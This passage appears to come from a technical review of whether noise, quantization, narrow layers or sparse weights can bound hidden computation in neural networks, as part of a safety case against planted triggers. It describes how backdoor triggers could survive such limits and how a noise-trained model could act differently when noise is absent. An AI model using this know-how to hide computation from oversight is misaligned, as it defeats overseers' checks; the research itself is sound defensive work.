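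The researchers also asked the models about perturbations to single sentences. When there was no perturbation, each model falsely reported one in at most 12.6% of trials. At the strongest noise that still let the models answer simple questions, most reported a perturbation in at least 95.9% of trials. According to their documentation, none of these models had been trained with either kind of perturbation. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model trained with noise would have an incentive to behave differently when the noise is absent. If developers keep the noise on in both training and deployment, it no longer distinguishes the two.

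### Noise as a resource for the network

A network can also use the noise to compute. The commenter noted that activations close to the noise level have non-linear effects. For example, a neuron with the common ReLU rule outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so an input of −1 gives 0 without noise. Noise with standard deviation 1 sometimes pushes that input above zero, which raises the average output to about 0.083. With the same noise, an input of −2 gives an average of about 0.008. A later layer that averages many such neurons can therefore recover values that the threshold would otherwise block. The capacity bound already accounts for this because it covers any later processing, but an explanation of the network that leaves out the noise would miss this mechanism.

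The noise is also a source of random numbers. A network could misbehave whenever the noise falls in some rare range, without any trigger in the input. This requires no information about the input to pass through the noisy point, so no capacity bound rules it out.

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean data from noisy inputs. Their analysis found that training with noise favours neurons that stay off most of the time, go well past the ReLU threshold when they turn on, and specialise in distinct features. Enlarging a neuron's input weights doesn't give it a safer margin, because that enlarges the noise equally. In a network of 10,000 neurons trained on compressed descriptions of small photographs, fewer neurons were active for each image as the noise increased, and no neuron was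 permanently off. The neurons stayed sparse when the researchers removed the noise after pretraining, and the noisy pretraining didn't reduce final performance except at the highest noise levels.

This supports the hope that noise leads to strong and distinct features, but other results are less encouraging. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) argues that dropout pushes networks towards redundant codes, which spread each piece of information over many neurons and correct errors as it passes through the network. If each of N layers erases a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)^N of its capacity, while an error-correcting code keeps 1 − D however many layers there are. With D = 0.1 and 50 layers, the first keeps 0.5% and the second 90%. Adding noise at more layers therefore doesn't necessarily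 reduce capacity much further.

Noise also doesn't reliably make a network easier to interpret. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted all the possible explanations of very small networks. Training with noisy inputs reduced the average number of circuits that could account for a network's behaviour from 52.3 to 28.6. But the number of interpretations that fitted each circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations more than doubled.

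### Counting bits in image classifiers

Researchers have used noise to count bits inside trained image classifiers since at least 2020. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, wanted to know which regions of an image a network needs for its decision. They took two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and replaced part of the signal in one intermediate layer with noise:

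Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where R is the original activation and ε is noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. For each image, an optimizer adjusted λ at every location so that as little information as possible passed while the network still recognised the object.

The exact amount of information in Z is too hard to compute, because it depends on the distribution of Z over all images. Schulz and colleagues replaced that distribution with a normal one and proved that this can only overestimate the information. At λ = ½, signal and noise have equal power, so the capacity formula gives 0.5 bits per activation, while their estimate gives 0.64. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none. On 11,849 images with a box drawn around the object, 62% of the highest-scored pixels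 for ResNet-50 lay inside the box, compared with 47% for the best earlier method.

A score of zero guarantees that the network can classify the image without that region, but Schulz and colleagues state that the network might still use the region's information when there is no noise. This is the main weakness of adding noise only for an analysis. An attacker's trigger could lie in a region with a score of zero, because the network doesn't need that region to classify the image.

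Murphy instead trained networks with the noise in place, and these are the closest existing systems to the commenter's proposal. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, so only attention moves information between them. Murphy used a small one, with 12 layers and 36 attention heads, and put a noisy bottleneck on every message that a head writes to the residual stream. A small encoder turns the head's output into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, the network draws a random sample from it, and a decoder turns the sample back into an update. The training loss includes a penalty for each message, equal to a constant β times an upper bound on the message's average information.

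The models sorted photographs into 100 classes. The unmodified transformer reached 78.2% accuracy, and a model with no attention reached 69.2%. Allowing about one nat of information through attention for every ten patches, or about 28 bits per image, raised accuracy by one to two percentage points over the model with no attention. About one nat per patch added roughly two more. With β set to zero, accuracy was within about one point of the unmodified model's. Because the MLPs were unrestricted, the network could still classify most images correctly when no information passed through the limited channel.

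The restriction made the heads' messages easier to understand. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent anything noticeable, and 99% of patches received a message of less than half a nat. This head seemed to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, and the head's signal shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. At β = 4, four heads were active, and at β = 0.01 all 36 were. Explaining one head that sends a fraction of a bit is still far from explaining the dense communication in the more accurate models.

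As a safety measure, this design has the same weakness as every penalty, because β penalizes precise messages only on average over the training images. Each encoder determines its own noise level, so someone who set the weights could make the noise negligible for one chosen image.

### Bounds from privacy research

Privacy researchers face a similar problem when a user wants to send a network's intermediate activations to a remote server without revealing the original image. Adding noise can limit what the server learns. In the Meta study *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024) added noise to the activations just before the final classifier and calculated how accurately anyone could reconstruct the input.

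Their bound rests on a simple comparison. Change the input by a small vector with entries ε(k), and measure the length ‖z‖ of the resulting change in the activations. If that change is small relative to the noise, nobody can reliably tell the two inputs apart. For noise with standard deviation σ, every unbiased estimate of the k-th input value has variance

Var ≥ ε(k)² / (exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1).

If changing a pixel by 0.05 moves the activations by a tenth of σ, any unbiased estimate of that pixel has a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. This bound doesn't cover attackers who use outside knowledge of what images usually look like, because their estimates can be biased.

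| Data and network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 97.9% | 95.1% | Substantial, but rounding pixels to black or white defeats it |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), small network | 70% | 50% | Close to preventing a decent reconstruction |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | Practically none |
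| ImageNet (1,000 classes), Swin-T | 64% | 54% | Practically none |

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Chaudhuri and colleagues call the bounds "useless for all practical purposes". Reconstructions that the bounds allowed looked the same as the originals. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small throughout, but accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in the one case where the guarantee came close to protecting photographs.

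The number of activations is part of the problem. ResNet-18 produced 25,088 of them for an image with 24,843 values, so even weak signals in each could add up to a full description of the image. The factor d in the capacity formula has the same effect. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend combining noise with fewer activations. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) later describes something similar for text, a training penalty that makes each vector noisier and removes some of the vectors.

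### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested the full proposal on a language model, with noise during both training and use, a cap on activation size, and a calculated bound on the unexplained remainder. Several recent studies have tested parts of it for other purposes.

*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) applies the capacity formula to a system built on Llama 3 8B that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. Such systems often ignore the documents and rely on what the model learned in training. Teng compressed each piece of evidence into four numbers, scaled them to a power of about 1, and added noise with variance 1. The formula gives 2 bits per reasoning step, while the paper states a budget of 2 to 4 bits. Teng did not compress the question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the system's accuracy was 76.5%, compared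 with 71.2% for a version without the bottleneck.

Replacing the four numbers with values from other examples cut accuracy by 35.3 points. That suggests a few bits can decide a model's answer, although the wrong values may have misled the model as well as depriving it of information. The tests also showed that the channel's narrow width and the noise both limit what it carries. An estimate of how much information about the question the evidence channel carried rose from 0.47 bits to 2.38 when Teng removed the noise, and to 10.85 with the noise kept but the channel widened to all 4,096 dimensions. These estimates are only reliable for comparing versions with each other.

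The evidence also reached the model as ordinary text after each step, and removing that path lowered the score by 8.2 points. Removing the full-width path for the question lowered it by 23 to 33 points, depending on the dataset. So this result doesn't show that a whole language model can run on a few noisy bits. *VIB-AVSR* (2026) also put a bottleneck with noise and a penalty inside a Llama model, but applied it only to the hidden states for audio, to make speech recognition more robust.

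The harm from adding noise throughout a model is clearer for dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. The researchers suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, which would use up capacity and give an analyst more places to search.

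Analog chips provide evidence about noise that stays on while a model is in use. These chips save energy by multiplying numbers with physical quantities such as electrical conductance, which makes every calculation slightly inexact. *Noisy Machines* (2020) described noisy networks as having reduced capacity and lower accuracy, and recovered part of the loss by injecting noise during training. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, adapted Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to analog noise. The adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, reduced the errors that noise causes when fine-tuning Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that pretrained transformers are most sensitive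 to noise in the matrices that attention uses to choose and copy information.

The most detailed figures on how much accuracy is lost come from *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), which trained Llama 3.1 8B with a noise level of 6.7%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy was 78.9% without noise, 75.3% at a noise level of 4%, and 67.7% at 6.7%.

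Noise levels in analog hardware give only a rough idea of the signal-to-noise ratio in the residual stream. Noise equal to 4% of the typical size of an activation has 0.16% of its power. If the remainder held 20% of the variance, it would have 125 times the power of the noise and could carry about 14,300 bits per token. With the same noise, the remainder would have to shrink to 0.0016% of the variance to carry only 29 bits per token.

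## Reliable computation from noisy parts

The capacity formula gives a limit on how much information can pass through a single noisy point. A hidden computation in a deep network usually has to pass through many such points, and noise can corrupt its intermediate results at each one. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. They found that a computation can usually tolerate noise if it has enough spare components. A safety case therefore needs to estimate how many spare components a hidden computation would need and whether the network has them.

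### Majority votes

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, modelled a computer as a network of gates. Each gate takes a few bits as input and outputs one bit, which is wrong with probability p, independently of the other gates. Without protection, the errors soon drown the signal. If a loop of gates stores one bit and each pass flips it with probability p, then after s passes the bit is right with probability

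½ + ½(1 − 2p)^s.

With p = 0.005, this is 68% after 100 passes and practically 50% after 1,000.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of each calculation and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability

η′ = p + (1 − 2p)(3η² − 2η³).

The first term accounts for failures of the voting gate itself. The squares and cubes appear because at least two copies must be wrong for the majority to be wrong. With p = 0.005, one vote lowers an error rate of 2% to about 0.6%, and further votes keep it just above 0.5%. But if p is 1/6 or more, repeated votes push any error rate towards 50%.

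The number of gates in a complete computer built this way triples with every additional step of depth, which is a factor of about 10^76 for a calculation 160 steps deep. Von Neumann therefore proposed a second scheme, multiplexing, which replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that are all meant to carry the same bit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. After each operation, a restoring stage mixes the wires at random and pushes the bundle back towards all ones or all zeros.

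With p = 0.005, a bundled operation fails about 3% of the time for N = 1,000 but less than once in a billion times for N = 10,000. Von Neumann calculated that a machine with 2,500 tubes would need N = 14,000 to run for eight hours between errors. Raising N by another 25% would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Reliability therefore requires a lot of redundancy at first, but further improvements require relatively little more.

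### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's constructions show that reliable computation is possible below certain noise levels. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, proved a limit for every circuit design. A gate that fails with probability p passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2p)² of the information its result contains about any one input to the circuit. Information can reach the output by several paths, and if each gate has k inputs, the number of paths can grow by a factor of k with each layer. If k(1 − 2p)² is 1 or less, the additional paths cannot make up for the loss along each path.

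*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) restates the theorem for a function that depends on n inputs. Let δ be the permitted error rate of the final output, and let Δ = 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

- If k(1 − 2p)² > 1, the circuit needs a depth of at least log(nΔ) / log(k(1 − 2p)²).
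- If k(1 − 2p)² ≤ 1, then n can be at most 1/Δ.

For gates with two inputs, the threshold is an error probability of p ≈ 0.146 per gate. Above that, even an output that may be wrong 30% of the time can depend on at most eight inputs, however many gates the circuit has. At lower error rates, computation may be possible, but the circuit has to be deeper than one without noise. With p = 0.05, a million inputs and a final error rate of 10%, it needs at least 28 layers, compared with 20 without noise.

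The true limit can be lower than 0.146. Researchers know it exactly for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. For two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of 0.0886, and *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) extended it to formulas made from any two-input gates. For odd k, Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, proved that the limit for formulas is

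½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 3 this gives von Neumann's 1/6. For large k it is close to ½ − 0.63/√k.

Neurons in a language model have thousands of inputs. For k around 4,096, this formula allows reliable computation up to a failure rate of about 49.0%, and the general bound rules it out only from about 49.2%. "Reliable" here means only that the output beats a coin toss by some fixed margin on every input, since the last gate can fail like any other. Still, noise that would prevent reliable computation in a circuit of two-input gates hardly restricts a network of neurons with thousands of inputs. Such a network doesn't necessarily need much extra depth to tolerate the noise. According to *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth*, unreliable threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a fixed value as a simple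 neuron does, can compute reliably in a bounded number of layers.

### Recurrent networks that forget

The strictest results concern recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and use the activations of a fixed set of units as their memory. Maass and Orponen showed in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any amount of noise reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. A finite automaton can recognise only regular languages. It can check whether a sequence contains an even number of ones, but not whether brackets nested to any depth all match.

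Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that Gaussian noise limits these networks much further. For each network there is a number r such that its output for any sequence longer than r symbols depends only on the last r. No such network can therefore reliably recognise the sequences that begin with 0, whatever its weights, number of units or noise level.

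The proof relies on Gaussian noise having no maximum size. The activations stay within a bounded range, so the noise has some chance of moving the network from any state into any region of that range. At every step, the next state therefore has a probability of at least c of being independent of the current one. After r steps, the effect of the earlier history has shrunk to at most (1 − c)^r of its original size.

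This argument needs bounded activations, a fixed number of units, and noise that can be arbitrarily large. If the noise never exceeds some sufficiently small size, recurrent networks can recognise every regular language, including the language of sequences that begin with 0. Rounding errors are bounded in this way, so low numerical precision doesn't necessarily make a network lose stored information.

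The number r can also be enormous. Suppose 101 units each store a copy of one bit. At every step, each unit takes a majority vote over all the copies, and noise flips its result with probability 0.1. The network loses the bit only if noise flips at least 51 results in the same step, which has a probability of about 10^−24. The network eventually forgets the bit, as the theorem requires, but far too late to help with safety. In general, stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it, and reliable computation needs massive parallelism (Gács, 1986).

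Training can find noise-resistant codes without help from a designer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function of recurrent networks. Training with this noise pushed the neurons to the extremes of their range, where small disturbances have little effect. The activations then formed separate clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton, with stable and deterministic transitions between them.

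The theorem doesn't apply to transformers because their memory grows with the text. Attention can read the first token directly from any later position, so the information passes through a few noisy points instead of one for every symbol in between. A model that writes out its reasoning can also store intermediate results as tokens, and noise in the activations doesn't corrupt tokens already written.

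Even without such a memory, a feedforward network, in which signals move only from earlier to later layers, can overcome Gaussian noise without extra neurons. Maass and Sontag showed that multiplying all the weights by a large enough factor makes the network as reliable as desired. Their model adds noise to each neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. The neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, but large weights push the sum so far from zero that the noise almost never changes its sign. For noise to limit computation, the weighted sum itself therefore has to be capped, because capping only the outputs still lets large weights overcome the noise.

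### Information loss along a chain of layers

Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, calculated how much depth adds to such a limit. In their model, a message W passes along a chain of n steps. Each step can process what it receives in any way, and then sends d numbers to the next step through Gaussian noise. If a hard cap limits the power of every transmission to E times the noise power per number, then

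information after n steps ≤ (1 − 2Q(√(dE)))^n · H(W),

where H(W) is the entropy of the message in bits and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With d = 1 and E = 1, at most 68% of the information survives each step, and at most five billionths of a one-bit message survive 50 steps.

If only the *average* power is limited, the decay is far slower, in proportion to log log n / log n, because the chain can use rare, strong signals. Suppose each step sends a signal eight times the size of the noise about 1.4% of the time and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average power below 1. The next step rounds what it receives to 0 or 8 and is wrong about once in 30,000 times. About 0.1 bits then survive 50 steps, roughly 20 million times the most the hard cap would allow.

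A similar limit applies when a bit spreads through a binary tree, where each node passes it to two others. If every connection flips the bit with probability p, information about it reaches arbitrarily deep levels only if 2(1 − 2p)² > 1, which again puts the limit on p at 0.146. With Gaussian noise and an average power limit, Polyanskiy and Wu found no such threshold, so some information gets through at any noise level. So with only an activation penalty, adding noisy layers gives little protection against a planted trigger.

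### Neural networks built from faulty neurons

A hidden computation has to process information as well as preserve it, and the neurons that correct its errors are noisy too. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) designed networks that overcome this problem. Their neurons have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the connections into them fail at random. Repeating a continuous value over N neurons reduces the noise only to σ/√N, so they used a more efficient code modelled on grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their location.

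A grid code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles of different lengths. A cycle of length 5 can't distinguish 3 from 8 or 13, but a cycle of length 7 can, and together the two cycles identify any whole number from 0 to 34. To decode the number, the network adds up each cycle's support for every candidate. The contributions reinforce one another at the correct value and tend to cancel elsewhere.

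Zlokapa and colleagues showed that if the noise and the failure rate are below certain thresholds, a network can compute a logical formula of N gates with a total error probability of at most ε, using a number of neurons proportional to N log(N/ε). The number of neurons per gate therefore grows only logarithmically with N. In a simulation of a single logic gate, a code with ten cycles and 3,000 copies tolerated Gaussian noise of σ ≈ 1.4 together with a 70% failure rate. These networks were designed by hand, so the result does not show that training would find them.

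The thresholds assume that each neuron has a limited number of inputs. Without that limit, the network can tolerate any amount of noise, but the number of neurons grows as e^(aσ²) for some constant a. If a given level of noise multiplies the number of neurons by 7, doubling σ raises the factor to about 2,400. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares the transition from reliable to unreliable networks with the error thresholds of quantum computers, which also depend on redundant codes. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) uses the bound of Evans and Schulman to study a receiver whose entire computation is noisy. When the noise is strong or the circuit is deep, keeping even a few relevant bits may require a limit on depth or exponential redundancy.

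### The price of a hidden bit

The same trade-off applies to the noisy residual stream. Suppose a hidden mechanism writes a bit as +0.1 or −0.1 noise standard deviations on each of 1,000 coordinates. A later layer that sums these coordinates receives a signal of ±100 and noise with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so it misreads the bit with a probability of about 0.0008. A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has room for four such bits, well below the 29-bit ceiling for the same signal strength. More elaborate codes could come closer to the ceiling.

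If the mechanism needs the bit for 50 layers, with fresh noise after each one, it has to read and rewrite the bit at every layer, and the chance that the bit ends up wrong is about 4%. Using 2,000 coordinates per bit lowers this chance to about 0.02% but leaves room for only two bits. So at a signal strength of 0.1, hidden computation is still possible despite the noise, but each bit takes up many coordinates.

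The bound of Polyanskiy and Wu shows when the price becomes impossible to pay. For a hard cap on the whole remainder and 4,096 coordinates, it gives:

| Typical size of the remainder at the cap, in noise standard deviations per coordinate | Most information that survives one crossing | Most that survives 50 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | about 10^−14 % |
| 0.02 | 80% | 0.0014% |
| 0.03 | 95% | 6% |
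| 0.05 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The change between 0.02 and 0.05 is abrupt. At 0.02, the capacity formula alone still allows about 1.2 bits per crossing, which is enough for a trigger, but almost none of that information can survive 50 crossings. Depth therefore strengthens the limit considerably, but only against computations that need many layers, because a mechanism that writes a bit in one layer and uses it in the next crosses the noise only once.

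A size of 0.02 requires noise with 2,500 times the power of the remainder. If the explanation misses 0.01% of the variance, the noise has a quarter of the total variance, which a model might tolerate. If the explanation misses 20%, the noise has 500 times the total variance, which would probably destroy most of the model's useful computation.

Attention makes the requirement stricter because a hidden computation can spread one bit over many tokens, so the bound must count the coordinates of all of them. With 100 tokens, a size of 0.01 per coordinate gives the same total signal as 0.1 on a single token, and the bound again allows almost all of the information to survive. Noise effectively prohibits hidden computation only if the signal-to-noise ratio, summed over every coordinate and token the computation can use, is at most about 1. A hard cap must enforce this limit on every input, and the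 bit must have no path around the noise, including through the exact strengths of explained features.

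## Limits on width, precision and number of weights

Noise strong enough to stop a hidden computation usually disrupts useful computation as well. A developer could instead give the network fewer coordinates per layer, less precise numbers or fewer weights. These limits hold on every input and need no random numbers. But they apply to the whole network, not just the part that remains unexplained, and a harmful behaviour may need only a tiny part of the capacity they allow.

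### How many messages fit in a layer

Suppose each of a layer's m coordinates lies between −R and R, and later layers can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least r. Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2R/r distinguishable values. The number N of different messages that the layer can pass on therefore satisfies a bound given in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

log2 N ≤ m log2(1 + 2R/r).

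Coarse rounding is a weak limit for layers as wide as those in current language models. A coordinate stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values, so a layer of 4,096 coordinates can pass on at most 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits per token. Even at one bit per coordinate, the limit is 4,096 bits. A developer would have to shrink the layer to three 8-bit numbers to get below the 29 bits per token that strong noise would allow.

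Rounding is at least a hard limit, because it also restricts someone who sets the weights directly. But the code has to round the residual stream itself, not just the copy that each module reads. Otherwise the stream keeps its finer digits and the network can recover them. For example, if the copies are rounded to whole numbers, a module reads 3.3 as 3. If a layer then adds 0.25, a later module reads 3.55 as 4, and the two readings together place the original value between 3.25 and 3.5.

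### Storing features and computing with them

Superposition works only if few of the stored features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example with three features stored in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into 0. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

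The number of features in a layer can grow exponentially with its width. This is consistent with the counting bound, because only the choice of active features takes up bits. Specifying which 64 of a million features are active takes about 980 of the 32,768 available bits.

Computing new features from stored ones takes more resources than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute a list of q ANDs, where each AND is on only if two particular input features are both on. The architecture is fixed, so only the weights determine which AND is at each position in the list.

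The proof counts the possible lists of ANDs. The same q ANDs can appear in q! orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own setting of the weights. Weights with B bits in total have only 2^B settings, so B must be at least log2(q!), which is roughly q log2 q. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has on the order of m² bits, so it can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs.

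For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights holds about 134 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 6.3 million outputs. The bound makes no assumption about the activation function or how the neurons connect. It also holds when some errors are allowed, as long as the functions in the family differ on enough inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound.

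They also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √q · log q neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both input features to every neuron in the set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total, so one active input gives 0 and two give 1. Because the sets overlap, some neurons fire for the wrong AND. The next layer averages over each set, which dilutes these errors, and a threshold then removes them. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the same arrangement in small networks trained in the usual way. The design assumes that at most two inputs are active at once, and the number of neurons needed to support more grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

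*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that seems to be much narrower than this limit allows. The network computes the AND of every pair of features, which for 1,000 features means 499,500 ANDs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. A later layer reads off the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons that connect to both features. According to one of the paper's theorems, the network needs a width of only about the square root of the number of *features*, ignoring logarithmic factors, while Adler and Shavit's limit requires at least about the square root of the number of *ANDs*.

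The two results are compatible because computing the ANDs of all pairs is a single fixed function, so the weights don't have to store which ANDs to compute or in which order. The logarithmic factors can also be enormous. In a version where each input feature has its own coordinate, the width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

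Errors also build up when a network repeats such steps, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that restore clean on-or-off values after each step. Ignoring logarithmic factors again, a deep network of width 4,096 can then imitate a logic circuit about 262,000 gates wide if few gates are active at a time.

### A family of functions and a single function

Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a network that must be able to realize *every* function in a family. It shows that some functions in the family need many bits, but it doesn't set a minimum for any particular function. A safety case has to rule out particular harmful functions, some of which have very short descriptions. For example, a network might follow the rule "misbehave if features A and B are both active". Choosing A and B from 4,096 features takes only 23 bits, because there are about 8.4 million possible pairs. A limit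 of 134 million bits rules out long, arbitrary lists of such rules, but it doesn't prevent the network from containing one such rule.

The version of the bound that tolerates errors is even less useful against triggers. Adler and Shavit point out that if the functions in a family differ on only one input, an algorithm with no parameters can compute each of them correctly on every other input. A model with a planted trigger differs from a harmless model in this way.

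Larger computations can also be cheap relative to the whole network. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, calculated how many small networks, each d neurons wide, fit into a large one that is D neurons wide. If at most z of them are active on any input, the number is on the order of

D² / (z²d²),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 4,096, d = 8 and z = 2, this gives about 65,000 small networks, compared with 512 if each had its own neurons. The main obstacle is interference. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, whose weights are still present and feed the errors back in the next layer. The calculation corrects an earlier post, *Circuits in Superposition*, in which these errors grew too quickly from layer to layer.

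Among 65,000 circuits, one more adds very little interference. A limit on the total would therefore rule out a hidden circuit only if the known circuits used nearly all of the capacity, and no existing method can measure this precisely enough. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They run a sparse autoencoder, calculate each feature's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. In toy models, their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the known values. But a feature active on one input in a million has a tiny share and barely changes the estimate.

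Training may not find such tightly packed solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply the ReLU function to 100 separate features. The network did better than the obvious strategy of computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the training target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

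Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later removed the mixing and replaced the squared error in the training loss with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors on individual features more heavily. With this loss, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, used each neuron for 10 to 12 features, and handled all the features about equally well. So changing the loss can be enough to make a network learn to share neurons among computations. Someone setting the weights by hand could use a packed design under any loss.

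### Fewer bits per weight

Engineers often quantize a model's weights, rounding them to a few bits each to save memory. This also limits how much the weights can store. Quantizing a billion weights from 16 bits to 4 reduces their capacity from 2 gigabytes to 500 megabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that ordinary training stores 3.6 bits per weight, so quantizing to 4 bits would remove most of the extra space that someone could use by setting the weights deliberately.

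Rounding also erases anything hidden in the digits it removes, unless the person who hid it planned for the rounding. But 500 megabytes is still more than a hundred million times the 23 bits that a simple trigger needs. Adler and Shavit's result also limits compression, because a network that must perform many arbitrary functions needs at least as many bits as it takes to specify them. A developer therefore can't compress the network until only harmless functions fit, since small harmful functions need less space than most useful ones.

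### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the number of connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell during roughly the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. Because most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

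The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimizer searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Disabling only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

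The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A different circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. Very long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability.

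Connections outside the circuit matter more for limiting hidden computation than those inside it. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, and an analyst could check the other 32 by hand. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The bracket circuit also encodes depth in the exact strength of an activation, which an explanation that treats the activation as only on or off would leave out.

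Reducing the number of nonzero weights doesn't reduce the number of stored bits in proportion, because the position of each nonzero weight also carries information. Gao and colleagues note that specifying the positions of L nonzero weights among N takes on the order of L log N bits. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, each position adds about 11.4 bits to the 16 bits for the value. Ten million nonzero weights could then hold about 34 megabytes, compared with 20 megabytes for a dense network with ten million weights. Sparsity makes the computation easier to follow, but it doesn't tightly limit how much information the network can store.

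In his post on activation, circuit and weight sparsity, Leo Gao writes that the main advantage of zeroing weights is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights, the accidental connections that a shared residual stream creates. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge in their 2026 review.

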